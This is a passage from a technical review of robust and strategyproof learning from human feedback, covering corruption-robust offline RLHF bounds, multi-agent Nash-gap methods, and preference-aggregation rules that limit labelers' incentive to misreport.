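Mandal and colleagues assume that each task lasts H steps and that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Their method first computes a robust estimate of the reward by looking for the reward function and the subset of comparisons that fit each other best. The subset may leave out a fraction ε of the comparisons.

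Finding the best subset exactly is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. With 1,000 comparisons and ε = 0.05, it sets aside the 50 least probable under the current reward function, refits the function to the other 950, and repeats until the fit barely improves. This works if the attacker changes only labels. To also handle altered trajectories, the algorithm first rescales the features using a robust estimate of how they vary and removes outliers.

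The method assumes a single true reward function. If 5% of labelers sincerely want something different from everyone else, their comparisons may be the least probable, and the algorithm may discard them as it would an attack. The method is therefore poorly suited to subjective opinions unless the developer has decided that the minority view should not count.

If the data say little about some combinations of features, the estimate can be far from the truth even when it fits the comparisons well. The algorithm therefore builds a confidence set, which contains every reward function whose average log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the estimate's:

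ζ = 6εH√d + (2d/N) log(HN/δ)

Here N is the number of comparisons and δ is the allowed chance of failure. More data shrinks the second term but not the first, because the attacker's share of the data stays the same.

The learner then applies pessimism, choosing the policy with the best worst-case performance across the reward functions in the set. Suppose policy A scores anywhere from 2 points below a reference policy to 9 points above it, depending on which reward function is correct, and policy B scores 1 to 3 points above it. The learner chooses B because its worst case is better. It measures policies against a reference because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

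A large margin can make the learner too conservative to improve on the reference. A reward function that scores every trajectory the same gives each recorded choice a probability of one half, so its average log-likelihood is −0.69. Once ζ exceeds 0.69, this function is always in the confidence set, and no policy is guaranteed to improve on the reference. With ten steps and ten features, this happens when ε is about 0.37%, however much data the developer has. A sharper proof might allow a smaller margin.

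The algorithm finds the pessimistic policy by searching the confidence set for the least favorable reward function. At each step, an existing offline learner that tolerates corrupted trajectories takes a candidate reward function and returns a policy and an estimate of its value. The search is manageable because, in linear MDPs, the value of the best policy is a convex function of the reward parameters, so any local minimum is also a global one.

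### How coverage affects the bounds

Mandal and colleagues prove a bound on the lost reward under each of three assumptions about coverage, or how well the data represent the situations and actions that a policy would produce:

- Under uniform coverage, the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. The robust estimate is then close to the true reward, so the method needs neither the confidence set nor pessimism.
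- Under a low relative condition number, the data need only cover the directions that matter for the target policy, the one the learner is trying to match.
- The bound for a bounded generalized coverage ratio keeps the previous condition and adds another, which limits how hard it is to reconstruct the target policy's average features from the data.

The table shows how each bound depends on ε and omits the factors for the number of steps, the number of features and the quality of coverage.

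| Coverage assumption | Dependence on ε | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | ε × e^√ln(1/ε) | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Low relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The paper describes the first rate as almost linear in ε. This is accurate when ε is tiny, but when ε is 1%, the rate is barely better than √ε.

The rate of ε^(1/4) comes from the search for the least favorable reward function. The existing offline learner returns only values, so the algorithm has to estimate slopes by changing the reward parameters slightly and comparing the results. If each value has an error of f, comparing points a distance s apart gives an error of about f/s in the slope. A larger s reduces this error but averages the slope over a wider range, which adds an error proportional to s. Choosing s = √f balances the two and leaves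 an error of about √f. Since f is of order √ε, the final error is of order ε^(1/4).

To avoid this loss, Mandal and his coauthors designed a new offline learner that also returns the average features of its policy. In a linear MDP, these averages are the slope, so the error stays at order √ε. This approach also takes far less computation. With ten steps, ten features and ε = 1%, the method that estimates slopes needs on the order of three trillion calls to the offline learner, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method that uses the new learner needs on the order of 100 if the coverage ratio ν is 1.

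The omitted factors are large. The best bound under partial coverage is of order ν√ε H² d^1.5. With ten steps, ten features, ν = 1 and ε = 1%, it is about 316, but the largest possible total reward in this model is about 32. The bound falls below that maximum only when the attacker has changed fewer than one comparison in 10,000. At ε = 1%, the bound also requires on the order of ten billion comparisons. The bound for uniform coverage contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of a trajectory's features. For ten steps, this factor can reach about 560.

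The results are therefore more useful for understanding how damage grows with ε than for predicting its size in a real system. The paper mentions preliminary simulations in a large gridworld, but its claims rest on the proofs. It leaves nonlinear reward functions and tests on language models to future work.

### Several agents with different rewards

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to n agents that act in the same environment, such as self-driving cars on a shared road. Each agent has its own reward function, and each pair of trajectories comes with n labels, one for each agent's preference. An attacker may again change a fraction ε of the items.

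When agents have different rewards, usually no policy is best for all of them, so the researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. They measure the distance from equilibrium with the Nash gap, which is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone. If one of two agents could gain 0.3 and the other 0.1, the Nash gap is 0.4.

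The algorithm estimates each agent's reward robustly, as in the single-agent method. For a given joint policy, it then makes an optimistic (high) estimate of what each agent could get by deviating and a pessimistic (low) estimate of what the agent gets by following the policy. With high probability, the difference is an upper bound on the true gap, and the algorithm chooses the joint policy that minimizes this bound.

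Under uniform coverage, the resulting gap is proportional to the number of agents and nearly linear in ε. Earlier work had shown that this dependence on ε is the best possible. Without uniform coverage, the data must cover an equilibrium and every case in which a single agent departs from it, because otherwise one could not tell from the data whether an agent gains by departing. Under this condition, called unilateral coverage, the gap is of order n√ε, plus terms that shrink with more data and computation. Whether √ε is the best possible when coverage is weaker than uniform remains open.

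Both of these algorithms must search all joint policies, which is infeasible for all but small problems. Nika and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker goal, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal may coordinate the agents and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. An algorithm in which the agents repeatedly adjust their policies can find an approximate equilibrium of this kind, with the same √ε dependence under unilateral coverage.

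The running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but slower than an exponential. One term is (nd)^log(1/ε). With ten agents and ten features, this term is about 1.6 billion at ε = 1% and about 65 trillion at ε = 0.1%. The computation therefore takes longer when a developer expects less corruption. The paper does not implement the algorithms.

### Corruption and self-interest

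The corruption model in these papers limits how many items can be wrong and makes no assumption about why. This is useful against an attacker with a small share of the data, but it does not cover cases where most people have a reason to misreport. If 60 of 100 labelers exaggerate their preferences in every comparison, ε is 0.6 and the theorems provide no guarantee.

Even when ε is small, a labeler can gain by lying. Suppose a labeler who supplies 1% of the comparisons lies to move the policy slightly toward an outcome that no one else wants. The loss to everyone else may still be well within the bound. The multi-agent paper analyzes the incentives of agents choosing how to act once the system has learned their rewards, but not whether labelers would gain by misreporting their preferences.

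## Strategyproof learning from human feedback and the replies to it, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, Kleine Buening and colleagues, including Mandal, showed that completely removing labelers' incentive to lie can mean losing almost all of the achievable welfare. They then designed a method that makes the incentive small under stronger assumptions.

### When misreporting pays

An RLHF method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the other labelers report. If J_i is labeler i's expected utility from the resulting policy, this means that

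J_i(honest report, others' reports) ≥ J_i(false report, others' reports)

for every labeler, every false report and every set of reports from the others. A method is approximately strategyproof if a false report can raise J_i by at most a stated small amount, ε.

In the paper, each labeler answers a fixed set of comparisons following the Bradley–Terry model. A labeler lies by answering as if their reward function put different weights on the features.

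Suppose labeler 1 cares only about the first of two features, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Action a has features (1/2, 1/2) and action b has (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 can pretend to dislike the second feature by reporting (1, −1).

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value implied by labeler 1's false report | 0 | 0.75 |

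With honest reports, a wins 1 to 0.75, but after the false report, b wins 0.75 to 0.5. Labeler 1 gains 1/4 and labeler 2 loses 1/2. The example applies to Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that estimates each labeler's weights and maximizes a cautious estimate of average utility. A similar example works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off labeler.

One liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten labelers each value action a at about 0.1 and b at zero, and an eleventh values a at zero and b at 0.01. Action b also scores high on a third feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler claims to care about that feature as much as the model allows, b's reported total rises just above a's. The developer then chooses b, and true total welfare falls from about 1 to 0.01. Lowering the 0.01 toward zero makes the remaining share of welfare arbitrarily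 small.

However, the loss is unlimited only as a proportion. The proof uses the sum of utilities, although the paper defines welfare as their average. If reported weights must stay within the same range as true ones, one liar among k labelers can lower average welfare by at most an amount proportional to 1/k.

### The cost of removing the incentive

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to deterministic voting rules with at least three possible winners. If voters may rank the alternatives in any order, the only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, which always elect the same voter's favorite.

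Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any election into an RLHF problem by treating each alternative as an action with its own feature. Labelers can then rank the actions in any order, so a strategyproof RLHF method would give a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that such a method must either follow one labeler or choose from at most two actions.

Letting one labeler dictate the choice or limiting it to two actions can both lead to low welfare. With ten labelers, suppose the dictator values action a at 1 and b at 0.99, while the other nine value a at 0 and b at 1. The dictator chooses a, for a total value of 1, when b would give 9.99. A method that only ever chooses between two actions does even worse when everyone agrees that both are nearly worthless and some other action is excellent. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labelers therefore achieves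 at most about 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has.

Following a randomly chosen labeler does not obviously help. Suppose each of the ten labelers has a different favorite worth 1, and all of them value the same compromise at 0.99. The random choice gives one person 1 and the rest almost nothing, while the compromise would give everyone 0.99.

The March 2025 version of the proof treats every strategyproof lottery as a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two options. This leaves out, for example, a rule that picks a labeler at random and then tosses a coin between that person's top two options. Labelers can't gain by lying under this rule, and it picks the compromise half of the time. But in a different case, where each labeler has two private favorites and ranks the compromise a close third, it never picks the compromise. The rule is therefore not a counterexample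 to the 1/k limit, but the proof needs to cover more cases.

### A median instead of an average

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming that the average feature values a policy can produce form a box, so the developer can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. For a chatbot, this might mean that any level of formality can be combined with any length of response.

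The best policy for a given set of weights then sets each feature with a positive weight to its maximum and each feature with a negative weight to its minimum. Each feature becomes a separate choice between two options, a case the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover.

Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, takes its name from maximum likelihood estimates, the weights that make a labeler's recorded choices most probable. It has four steps:

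1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from that labeler's comparisons.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, wider in directions where the comparisons carry little information.
3. Pick one set of weights from each confidence set and take the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks to get a set of plausible medians.
4. Choose the policy whose worst value over these medians is highest.

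With unlimited data, this method is exactly strategyproof. Suppose a labeler wants more of some feature. If the median weight on that feature is positive, the labeler already has the preferred outcome. If the median is negative, the labeler's honest report is above it, and raising the report changes nothing. Reporting a negative weight could only lower the median.

This argument fails without the box assumption. With the earlier actions a and b, more of the first feature means less of the second. If three labelers have weights (1, 0.4), (0.7, 1) and (0.7, 0), the medians are 0.7 and 0.4, so a wins by 0.55 to 0.525. The first labeler prefers b, by 0.75 to 0.7, and can get it by reporting (1, −1), which lowers the second median to zero. Real features often conflict in this way. For example, a response cannot be both very brief and very thorough.

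With limited data, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, so some incentive to lie remains. Let d be the number of features, n the number of comparisons per labeler and δ the allowed chance of failure. The labeler's gain from lying is at most

C κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here C is a constant and κ measures how poorly the labeler's data cover the policies the developer might choose. Mandal's earlier bounds for corrupted data could hold with coverage of only one target policy. This bound requires coverage of every policy the developer might choose, because a labeler's lie could lead the developer to any of them. Quadrupling the number of comparisons from every labeler halves the bound, but recruiting more labelers does not reduce it. C grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. One of its factors is about 5 when that reward is 1 and about 150 when it is 5.

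If everyone reports honestly, the paper bounds the loss of average welfare by

C √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C k κ* √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy alone. The same bound applies if labelers use any strategy that is always at least as good for them as the alternatives. Such a strategy may exaggerate a weight but never reverses its sign. The paper extends both bounds to MDPs.

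The first term is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and the second is the loss from limited data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with κ* = 1, the second term shrinks to the size of the first only when each labeler supplies k³ comparisons, or a million each for 100 labelers. This probably overstates how much data the method needs. The extra factor of k comes from replacing the labelers' estimates one at a time and adding up the possible changes, but the median of a list of numbers can't change by more than the number that changes most.

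### When the median picks the wrong side

Suppose the developer can set a single feature to −1 or +1, and three labelers have true weights of −0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 for it. The mean is 0.1 and the median is 0.4, so the developer would choose +1 using either. If the first labeler exaggerates and reports −2, the mean falls to −0.4 and the choice based on it changes to −1, but the median stays at 0.4.

Now suppose −2 is the true value. Average welfare is 0.4 at −1 and −0.4 at +1, but the median still selects +1. The reports are the same in both cases, so no method can ignore the −2 when it is exaggerated and also respond to it when it is sincere.

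The median weight can differ from the mean even with many labelers, which is a problem for the claim that the algorithm converges to the best policy as labelers and data increase. Suppose 60% of a population has weight +0.1 and 40% has weight −1. As the developer draws more labelers, the mean approaches −0.34 and the median settles at +0.1. The algorithm then chooses +1, which gives an average welfare of −0.34, when −1 would give +0.34. This example is not in the paper, but it meets the paper's stated assumptions.

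The problem is the step in the proof where the median is claimed to approach the mean as the number of labelers grows. The proof assumes that the chance of a labeler's weight being well above the mean is much less than one half, but in the example, 60% of labelers have weights 0.44 above the mean. The abstract by Kleine Buening and colleagues in the NeurIPS proceedings still says that the method converges "as the number of labelers and samples increases", and the only condition it mentions is coverage.

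No other strategyproof method would solve this. Suppose that in a second population 60% have weight +1 and 40% have −0.1, so that +1 is now the best choice. A strategyproof method can use only the sign of each labeler's weight, because if it used the size, some labeler could gain by misstating it. It must therefore treat the two populations alike, so it cannot be optimal for both. The same holds for approximately strategyproof methods if the gain they permit from misreporting is small enough. Under the box assumption, the convergence claim holds if the population's mean and median have the same sign on every feature, as they do when weights are spread symmetrically around a nonzero mean.

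Statisticians and economists already knew this tension from simpler problems. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (2016) considers people who each want an estimate of the population mean to land close to their own value. By misreporting that value, a person can bring the sample mean closer to it, but not the sample median. When the distribution is symmetric, however, some other estimators that also give people no reason to lie have a smaller error than the median.

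### Limiting what a group can gain

Another approach is to let people misreport but limit how much influence they can get. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, group people by their favorite response. If a group makes up a share w of the population, then however it misreports, the probability of its favorite response can be at most

γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ + γ₂ = 1

A group that makes up 10% of the population can get its favorite at most 28% of the time when γ₁ = 0.8, and at most 10% of the time when γ₁ = 1.

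Standard RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model has no such limit, so when two responses are nearly tied, a small change in the reports can switch the model entirely from one to the other. Kim and colleagues also require each response's probability to be at least some fraction of the share of people who like it best.

A random dictatorship, which draws a person at random and follows their preferences, meets both requirements perfectly. But it requires knowing people's favorites, which pooled comparisons do not always reveal. Suppose half of the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison is a tie, and B is nobody's favorite. If the two halves instead ranked them B, A, C and C, A, B, every comparison would still be a tie, but B would be the favorite of half the population.

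Kim and colleagues therefore work out which population shares are consistent with the comparisons and choose a policy close to those shares. They tested the method on recommendation tasks and language models. They point out that their guarantee limits how overrepresented a group can become but does not stop an individual from gaining by lying. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and its favorite would appear 12% of the time under honest reporting. The group might still raise that to 28% by lying. The guarantee also considers only first choices, so it does not protect a compromise that everyone ranks second.

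### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues returned to strategyproofness in August 2026 with *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Their co-author Procaccia had worked with Mandal on the 2019 voting paper. The group asked how to combine reported preferences, and set aside the problem of estimating preferences from limited data, which Kleine Buening and colleagues had addressed.

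They consider a model that will face many questions, each with two possible responses. Let α be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let p be the probability that the model gives the first. They call the average of α(p − 1/2) over all questions the model's impact. Multiplying the impact by a person's weights gives the difference between that person's welfare under the model and under one that answers at random.

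Because welfare is a sum over questions, people can vote on each question separately. In voting by issues, the outcome depends only on which response each person votes for, and extra support for a response never makes the model less likely to give it. Nobody can gain by voting for the response they like less, so the rule is strategyproof. Majority voting on every question and random dictatorship are both examples. A single model that varies its answers can match, to any desired accuracy, the average welfare that a random dictatorship gives each person.

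Classical theorems show that random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule when people may have a wide enough range of preferences and the rule must follow a unanimous preference. Linear utilities narrow that range, so Wojtowicz and colleagues find a larger class of strategyproof rules. The 1/k limit does not carry over directly, because its proof gives each action its own feature and so allows every possible ranking.

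More freedom in choosing a rule does not guarantee good results. In the 60/40 population above, a random dictatorship has a 60% chance of setting the feature to +1, for an average welfare of about −0.07. This is better than the median's −0.34 but worse than random answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship's welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best welfare, even with a fixed number of people. But in the proof of the 1/k limit, nobody's utility is below zero and everyone's favorite is worth 1 to them, so a random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k.

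They also show that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, can be strategyproof. This requires that labelers always mark the response they prefer and that training and deployment questions have the same distribution. The model must also answer with the probabilities that the fitted rewards imply, instead of always giving the higher-scoring response. RLHF then works like voting by issues, and if each labeler supplies the same share of the labels on every question, RLHF is a random dictatorship.

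In the two-labeler example, noise lets labels reflect strength of preference, but it also gives labelers room to exaggerate. If both labelers always mark their preferred action, the trained model chooses b half of the time, and labeler 1 has nothing to exaggerate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labelers 1 and 2 mark b 56% and 38% of the time if they answer honestly, so the trained model chooses it 47% of the time. Labeler 1 can raise this to 53% by answering as if their weights were (1, −1), or to 69% by always marking b.

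Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much welfare a random dictatorship loses in practice, using data on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. They estimated each person's weights on 5 to 20 features and calculated the welfare that different rules would produce. A random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare on all four datasets, because none of them contained the damaging pattern in which a small group cares intensely and a large majority weakly disagrees. But on the language-model data, which covers 2,387 people, the random dictatorship, RLHF and direct maximization of average welfare each left some people worse off than random answers would have.

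The calculations assume that people's recorded choices are honest, so they measure what is lost by using a strategyproof rule, not how people would behave under one. They also infer how strongly people prefer an option from how consistently they choose it. Someone who answers erratically appears to care little, even if the outcome matters a great deal to them, so a minority with strong preferences could be hard to detect in this kind of data.
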